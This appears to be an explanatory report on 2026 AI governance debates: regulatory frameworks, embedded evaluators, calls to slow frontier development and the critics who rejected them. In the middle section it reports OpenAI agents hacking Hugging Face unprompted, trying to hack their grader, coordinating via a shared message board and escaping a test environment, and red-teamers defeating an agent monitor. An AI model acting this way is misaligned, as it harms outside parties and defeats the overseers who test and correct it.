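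He also wrote that governments might need stricter measures if AI systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

### How the testing would work

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislators that fills in many practical details Amodei had left open. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab with few sales so far, which would be exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties. A company with little money and a very efficient training method could still fall outside the framework, and Anthropic accepted that a threshold based on a model's abilities might eventually work better.

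Developers would first run their own tests and publish the results with each major new model. Every six months, they would also write a report assessing their overall risks, including those from much more dangerous models used only internally. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and an unredacted copy of the report, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

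A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones to companies at random. Funding could come from the government or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single customer. Anthropic acknowledged that few organisations could do the job in June 2026. In the long term, it preferred that a government agency with enough expertise do the evaluations.

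The government's power to act would have definite limits. An agency could step in only in four cases:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

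The agency could then seek fines, forbid the company to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offered legislators several options for limiting these powers. One would bar the agency from acting on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. Another would require it to persuade a court, with temporary orders available in an emergency. A third would require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a quick appeal.

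This is weaker than the comparison with aviation implies. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but the framework does not clearly require an outside evaluator to finish examining a new model before the public can use it. Anthropic said governments could begin with a lighter system and strengthen it later. The framework is also weaker than the tests Amodei described to the Senate in 2023, when he said a company should not be able to sell a model that failed. For incidents, it copies SB 53's narrow definition of a loss of control.

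Anthropic, by contrast, had become more demanding about state laws. In 2025 Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace them. The company now said Congress should not override state laws unless it passed rules at least as strong as the toughest in the framework. Even then, it said, the federal law should replace only state rules on the same narrow functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

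### The government blocks a model anyway

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Amodei's company, Anthropic, to suspend foreign users' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Amodei had shortly before asked for a carefully limited power to block models, but the department used a different power. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans. The order cited national security, but Anthropic said officials had given it no details of their concern, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

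Officials later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called these actions "improvised regulation" and reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off policy could not last.

The episode weakens the idea that companies could avoid government control if Congress passed nothing. Export law already let officials take a closed model offline with little warning and no published standard. Under Anthropic's framework, officials would have had to identify a specific violation, and the company could have challenged them quickly in court. But the episode also gives a reason to worry about Amodei's proposal, because an administration that acts without explanation under one law might stretch the next one too. The safeguards that Anthropic treated as optional would therefore matter a great deal.

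### Altman's and Hassabis's alternatives

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. It also relied on outside evaluators, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that they could not block a model's deployment. The institute added that most of what the proposal would need, such as agreed thresholds and qualified assessors, did not exist yet, and that policymakers would largely have to build it.

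Altman put most of his effort into promoting an international body. He raised it with heads of government at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and then in a *Financial Times* article on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for an American-led forum that would agree on standards, provide impartial analysis of what models could do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules.

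On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an AI oversight body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokers that polices them under a federal agency's supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and he hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

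| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would run it | A federal agency, using outside evaluators | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An American-led international forum |
| Duty on developers | Compulsory testing | Voluntary review, perhaps compulsory later | Follow the forum's standards to take part |
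| Penalty | Fines and limits on deployment | Possible loss of market access later | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |

Hassabis's plan was the most popular. Fortune (2026) listed Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the plan's supporters, along with the heads of the payments company Block and the software company Box. Altman and Musk praised it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

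The idea of an industry body appealed partly because it demanded the least at the start. Such a body can also pay the salaries needed to hire experts and begin work before Congress acts. Its weakness is that the companies would pay their own inspectors. Federal supervision helps with this only if the agency understands the technology well enough to notice lax inspections.

OpenAI changed its position on state regulation at about the same time. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked the White House to protect companies from state rules on frontier models. In July 2026, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. The three disclosure laws were similar and easy for OpenAI to accept, and they gave Congress a mild model to copy.

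The convergence revived accusations of regulatory capture. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly all startups, but like Altman's 2023 licensing threshold, they would cover a startup that became a serious competitor. The criticism applies better to the other two plans, which, as outlined, had no comparable thresholds.

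Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, opposed any new rules. *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation published by Andreessen Horowitz on 27 July, discusses his view that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it, and that existing laws might already cover many of the risks. Amodei had made the first argument himself about 2023 and 2024, so the two men differed mainly over whether the evidence had since become good enough to justify new rules. After Mythos Preview, Amodei had the stronger case on cyberattacks, because existing law punishes hackers only after they attack and does not require anyone to find out what a model can do before criminals get hold of it.

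### The employees' statement

In late July employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities ahead faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the American government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

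On 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later reached 1,171.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, even though Google and Meta employ far more people, and at most 18 came from Musk's xAI. The signatories were therefore not an even sample of opinion in the industry. But more than half the signatures came from Anthropic's competitors, so the statement is hard to explain as Anthropic's marketing.

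The signatories included research leaders at those competitors: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Amodei, Clark and Kaplan of Anthropic. Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading lab among the prominent names at the top of the list. Altman and Hassabis did not appear there. Senior scientists can influence their companies but cannot commit them to a policy, and the comments published with the statement were personal.

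The signatories of the joint statement wanted tools for a possible slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would include ways to check how much computing power a lab is using and for what, and rules about who may order a slowdown and when it ends. A person could sign while believing that AI should continue at full speed in 2026, which helps explain why the statement attracted people who disagreed about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race "to survive". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

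Building the tools first is sensible because, as Favaro and Clark had argued, a slowdown that nobody can verify rewards whoever cheats. But if the signatories were right that companies were close to automating AI research, the tools might arrive after they were most needed. Someone with Greenblatt's estimate of the risk could reasonably want companies to start slowing down while others worked on better verification. By September, Amodei was asking for a slowdown himself.

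## September 2026: Amodei's call to slow down and the rivals who agreed

Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's models had hacked another company that summer, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest four days before he published it. Several of Amodei's main competitors agreed with him almost at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

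While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. They were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and many of them worked together. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, carried out a brief independent investigation of how the agents had reasoned and collaborated.

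Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the break-in also brought to light an older failure, in which OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. This shows a limit of transparency laws, because a company can disclose only what it knows. An honest safety report written before the break-in would have left out the message board. Outside evaluators working in the company might have missed it too, but they would have had a chance of finding it.

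The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His forecast rests on the documented fact that the agents behaved this way, and on two assumptions. The first is that their successors will be much better at hacking, which recent progress makes likely. The second is that developers will not have fixed the behaviour by then, which is harder to predict. Developers might also train agents to hide the behaviour without removing it, which would be worse. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

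Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI attack had happened to it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, the first of which had 172 million views when Mok copied it.

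Coxon added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that many executives choose milder words with the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

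Trent thinks Anthropic has always used the fear of extinction as marketing, and he saw the events of that week as more of the same. Coxon's account fits that theory poorly, since he had just left the company and was telling the public not to trust it. His account suggests that his former colleagues' fear is real but has not stopped them from racing.

Amodei wrote that he had come to his new view over several months. Coxon's resignation may have affected when he published, but it was not one of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind.

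### Why Amodei wanted more time

Amodei's first reason for urging a slowdown was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack.

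Some outside evidence for the speed-up came in November, when METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic would therefore have had to halve its speed just to return to its late-2025 pace. This is why Amodei could ask for a slowdown and still promise that progress would "seem fast".

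He said that pacing meant companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He said it did not mean halting training.

Amodei also said he had not supported the 2023 pause letter because researchers had no good use for the time then. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers had models that did cheat and attack things. He believed that an extra year or two of work on such models, before AI reached critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

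This is a good answer for laboratory research. But the 2023 letter also called for using the time to write shared safety protocols, train auditors and set up regulators, none of which required studying a more capable model. An earlier start on that work would have been useful in September 2026, when Anthropic acknowledged, six days after Amodei's essay, that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside an AI company should be allowed to see.

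### The three steps

Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not need to take strictly in order.

| Step | What it would involve | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get lasting, employee-like access to each company | Each company, until governments require it |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
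| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The United States and its allies, and China |

Only the first step, admitting evaluators, bound Anthropic immediately. Amodei committed the company to it unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Evaluators can show that a company has broken a limit on the pace of development, but admitting them does not slow development. The limits were part of the second step, and Amodei did not offer to adopt one unilaterally.

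Amodei wanted a waiver from competition law for the second step. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that the risk of an antitrust investigation might deter labs from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefit was demonstrable. Hanley and Rao (2026), however, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks between companies.

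The case for a waiver from competition law depends on what the companies want to agree about. Customers lose nothing when two labs tell each other about a dangerous behaviour they have found, but they do lose something when labs agree to release better products later, which is the kind of agreement competition law exists to prevent. A waiver that allowed such delays would therefore be a much larger concession than one that only let labs share safety findings. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit on pace itself, since companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.

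Amodei wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which keep the most advanced AI chips out of the country. Anthropic had explained the reasoning in May, in *2028* (2026). It argued that if American and Chinese labs were evenly matched, both would feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments would hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind. A large American lead, the company said, would leave room for caution and make China more willing to negotiate. Anthropic hoped that tighter controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

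At the time, though, it said only that the American lead was "at least several months". Amodei wanted an extra year or two. If only American companies slowed down by that much, a lead of several months would be gone before the extra time ran out. So the plan works only if China slows too, either by agreement or because it cannot get chips. Anthropic had some grounds for expecting a lack of chips to slow China, since it cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce just 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

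The two halves of the China policy also conflict. An agreement to slow down would keep China in second place for as long as the controls lasted, which gives its government a reason to refuse. Amodei accepted that global coordination might be much harder than the rest of the plan. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it does not limit what either country builds.

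### Who agreed, and to what

Altman gave the most substantial reply. He agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. He also told employees that the company was considering slowing its AI development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. The delay came before Amodei's essay, so it was not a response, but it makes Altman's agreement more believable because OpenAI had already given up some time on the market.

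Hassabis supported the direction of the essay but left the details open and made no promise he could be held to. His response is consistent with his position at Davos in January, when he said he would back a pause if every company and country joined.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. He added that he had been warning about AI for years, and claimed that AI able to match people at most intellectual work is a bigger danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. He did not say that xAI would admit evaluators or slow its training. Agreeing required little of him, as had signing the 2023 pause letter. Anthropic was ahead of xAI, so xAI stood to gain if Anthropic slowed down.

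Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the call, as did Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and founding member of OpenAI, and Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which makes an AI agent for writing software. Microsoft trains its own models, so Nadella could have made commitments on its behalf. Karpathy and Wu have influence among engineers, but neither runs a frontier AI company.

Trent's list of the leaders who agreed within hours does not include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Sundar Pichai of Google. Without Pichai, Google's support came from its most prominent scientist rather than its chief executive.

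The wide agreement was less surprising than it appeared from the headlines, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the July employees' statement on tools for slowing down. Mowshowitz noted this at the time in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei went further by asking for such tools to be used. Of the three rival lab leaders who agreed with him, only Altman made a specific promise. Huang, Sacks, President Trump and several investors opposed the whole idea.

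Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. Each company decided this for itself, and outsiders had no agreed measure of how much the training had slowed.

### The evaluators at Anthropic

Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, it said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic said that many details were unsettled, including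 how evaluators should report their findings and who should pay them.

METR followed on 15 October. Six of its employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

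Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove any non-public information from what METR publishes. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed something, and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a fair reason for a company that wants the whole field to slow down, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help competitors accelerate theirs. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade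 secrets would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive was behind the redactions.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. This finding was made public, although it was probably unwelcome to Anthropic.

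Progress at the other companies was slower. At the end of September several companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks trying to defeat the system it uses to monitor its own agents. They found new weaknesses, which METR published on 22 October. This was useful, but it was one project on one system, well short of the lasting access that Altman had promised to match. Google and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December.

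### Can the evaluators be independent?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected that evaluators in this position would not be independent. Gyges (2026) had made a similar, detailed case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before METR's team moved in, arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR.

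METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that financial auditors face much stricter rules. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

Anthropic later published its own test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but they don't cover friendships. METR's operational independence is also questionable, because it cannot do this work unless Anthropic gives it access. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

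METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold is the best evidence against the charge that it would be lenient with its friends. The objection that METR lacks authority still stands. METR can publish a criticism, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it, and in 2026 no law required Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

More fundamentally, Cotra doubted that evaluators could "verify" safety yet, because companies do not make claims precise enough to check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass it. She wanted companies to publish the evidence so that many people could argue about it and standards could develop. On that view, the November redactions are a loss even if METR judged the hidden evidence perfectly, because outside researchers cannot learn from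 it.

### Karpf's case against Amodei

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a George Washington University professor who writes about the technology industry, asked who should be in charge of the slowdown. He granted that Amodei was sincere and right about the race to the bottom, but argued that an industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself when so much money is at stake. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

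Karpf focused on Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. He argued that those supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose severe fines. Without that legal requirement and the threat of fines, he expected something closer to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

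Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who sat at the next desk and earned a fifth of that, or $80,000, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. The one-fifth figure is Karpf's illustration, not a report of what METR pays, but the dilemma holds for any large gap in pay. Anthropic's June suggestion of paying evaluators from public money or a common industry fund would do more to address who pays them than how much they earn.

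Karpf went too far when he wrote that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's first step included a call for governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November he proposed legislation to do so. But Karpf's description was quite accurate for the autumn, when no government had acted and Anthropic was choosing its own inspectors.

As an alternative, Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argued that AI companies would slow themselves down if officials strictly enforced a law holding them liable for products that hack websites. The attack on Hugging Face shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this plan. A court could easily have assigned blame, because the victim and culprit were clear. But the economic damage was minimal, and paying for it would not have made OpenAI train its next model more slowly. Karpf's plan therefore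 needs fines far larger than the harm done so far, based on what a stronger model might have done. To set them, officials would need to know how a company had trained its models and what warnings it had missed, and they are unlikely to learn that without somebody inside the company.

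## September 2026: the leaders who rejected a slowdown

Three days after publishing his essay, Amodei repeated his case at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, on 15 September. Later in the same session, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued the opposite. He advised people to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). David Sacks and President Trump had already opposed a slowdown. By the end of the week, four customers had sued the companies whose leaders supported one.

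### Huang's engineering argument

Huang treats safety as part of making a good product. He said at Dreamforce that a company without confidence in its system should fix it before releasing it, but that the rest of the industry has no reason to slow down because of this. According to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), he thought the market and existing product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by their defective products, were enough to punish anyone who released a bad product. He saw no need for new laws or an exemption from competition law.

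Much of this is sensible. A company usually knows its own systems best, and it can hold back a faulty one without waiting for Congress. But OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. A promise not to release unsafe products would not have prevented that attack, and it would not slow research that uses unreleased models.

Calling safety an engineering problem also doesn't show that laws are unnecessary. Brakes are an engineering problem too, and governments still set standards for them and order recalls. Stanciuc reports that Amodei also used a car example at Dreamforce, describing a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record and then hears that a rival has had an accident, perhaps involving its brakes. Amodei wanted the carmaker to respond by looking at its own record.

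Altman, who spoke at the same conference, agreed with Huang that each company is responsible for its own safety. He said it was dangerous for a company to make slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same, and called the escape of OpenAI's agents a wake-up call. Unlike Huang, he was considering slowing his company down.

Huang also said that there was no upper limit on investment in computing infrastructure, much of which would go on chips like Nvidia's. Amodei argued that a slowdown need not be bad for business. He estimated that companies were getting only 5% to 10% of the value available from existing models, so sales could keep growing even if the models stopped improving. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but an AI company that slowed down alone could lose customers to a rival with a stronger model, which is why Amodei wanted the others to slow down too.

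### Did Huang change his mind?

In July Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He worried that science fiction was influencing policy and that an overreaction would weaken America's competitive position.

Huang later sounded more flexible. Trump phoned him on stage at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang did not use that word, but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science. He also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The exact date of this last remark is uncertain, because Dina's headline dates it to August but the article connects it with Trump's call.

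On 18 September CBS released part of an interview in which Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes him as wanting companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", regardless of what anyone else was doing. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said speed should not mean releasing unsafe products.

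Huang's position had changed only in part, though Dina considers it the opposite of his earlier one. The July interview shows that he had already dismissed the risk of extinction. A company can also ignore its rivals' speed and still slow down when its own systems misbehave. However, Huang no longer mentioned slowing the research itself, as opposed to delaying a product. By his earlier standard, OpenAI had good reason to slow down, since its agents had attacked another company without instructions. Later in September, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a secure test environment again, and it paused training for a second time.

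Huang also put the chance at zero only for AI wiping out humanity before 2030. This contradicts Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and said that AI developers thought it might happen. Amodei had warned in his essay of hijacked computers doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and someone could share Huang's confidence about 2030 and still want to prevent such attacks.

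Even for extinction, a low estimate alone would not justify Huang's advice. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which would justify some delay if delay reduced the risk. Huang can avoid this conclusion by putting the chance at exactly zero, but that would require far better evidence than calling extinction unlikely.

### Sacks: slow down and ask for nothing

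Sacks did not object to companies slowing themselves down. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and to stop asking for anything in return. But he objected to Amodei's framework, and wanted product liability to discipline AI companies instead of government approval of models.

This was a fair challenge, because Anthropic could admit evaluators and OpenAI could delay its Astra model without help from Washington, and leaders who believe their own warnings should accept some losses. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers while its competitors carry on. Sacks also treated everything the companies wanted as a favour to them. An exemption from competition law would be a favour, but compulsory testing and outside inspection would burden them.

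Karpf, who trusts the AI industry much less than Sacks does, also wanted to rely on liability. Europe will soon provide some evidence of how well that works, because new product liability rules covering software apply there from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless. However, only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the rules against OpenAI. Liability also remains a weak deterrent to the largest catastrophes.

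Sacks also attacked the motives behind the alarm. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". A company preparing to sell shares to the public would be taking a strange risk by arranging for an employee to denounce it, though the timing does invite suspicion.

### Trump: a hoax that helps China

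Trump rejected a slowdown while visiting Ireland. He said it would give China an advantage and blamed the concern on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The claim of a hoax does not fit the evidence or the Trump administration's own actions. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. In June Trump had signed an order to test how well AI models can hack, and his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds. A strong president can act in an emergency, as the suspension showed, but first needs to know what is happening inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could help provide that information.

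Trump's argument about China is much stronger, because a lead of several months would not survive a unilateral slowdown lasting the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Amodei replied that coordinated pacing, helped by export controls on chips, could preserve the lead. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman had called for a compact between Washington and Beijing. Neither idea can work without Trump, who could seek an agreement with China or tighten the chip controls, so his objection is partly a prediction about his own choices. In December 2025 he had loosened those controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers.

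A shorter slowdown would also carry less of the risk that worried him. If America is six months ahead and China's speed doesn't change, a three-month delay leaves America three months ahead. Whether three months of safety work is worth losing half the lead depends on how dangerous the next models are. Someone who calls the danger a hoax doesn't have to weigh the safety work against the lost lead.

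### Competition and open models

Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, objected that limits would hurt competition. Sacks had made a similar argument on the podcast in July, when American officials and companies were debating Chinese open-weight models. He said treating those models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, as quoted in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He noted that the coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines had both built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

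Those examples show that restrictions on open models would hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. They are less useful as an argument against limiting the pace of AI development, because Cursor and Thinking Machines took an existing model and trained it further. A rule that slowed only the largest new models would still have allowed that.

Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried hard to design proposals that would slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

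Palihapitiya's reasoning holds for a limit on pace that slows the leaders, because the companies behind them would have time to catch up. If the limit instead applied to any model above a fixed level of capability, followers would have to stop at the same level and the leaders would stay ahead. A limit on how fast each company may improve would also preserve the gap. Amodei's September essay left these details open, so Palihapitiya's worry was premature but not foolish.

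Unlike most defenders of open models, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face agreed that alignment mattered but said closed labs could not solve it. Outside researchers can examine and alter an open-weight model in ways that a closed model's owner would not allow, and many researchers working separately may find problems that one company's staff miss. A closed lab's mistake had also just harmed his company.

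Open release doesn't solve the problem by itself, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The two approaches could complement each other if evaluators inside a closed lab study dangerous models before release, while outside researchers test alignment methods on weaker open ones and publish everything they find. Open-weight models close to the frontier are harder to fit into Amodei's plan, because an agreement between American companies would not slow Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

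### When a slowdown becomes a cartel

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They accused the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to, customers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

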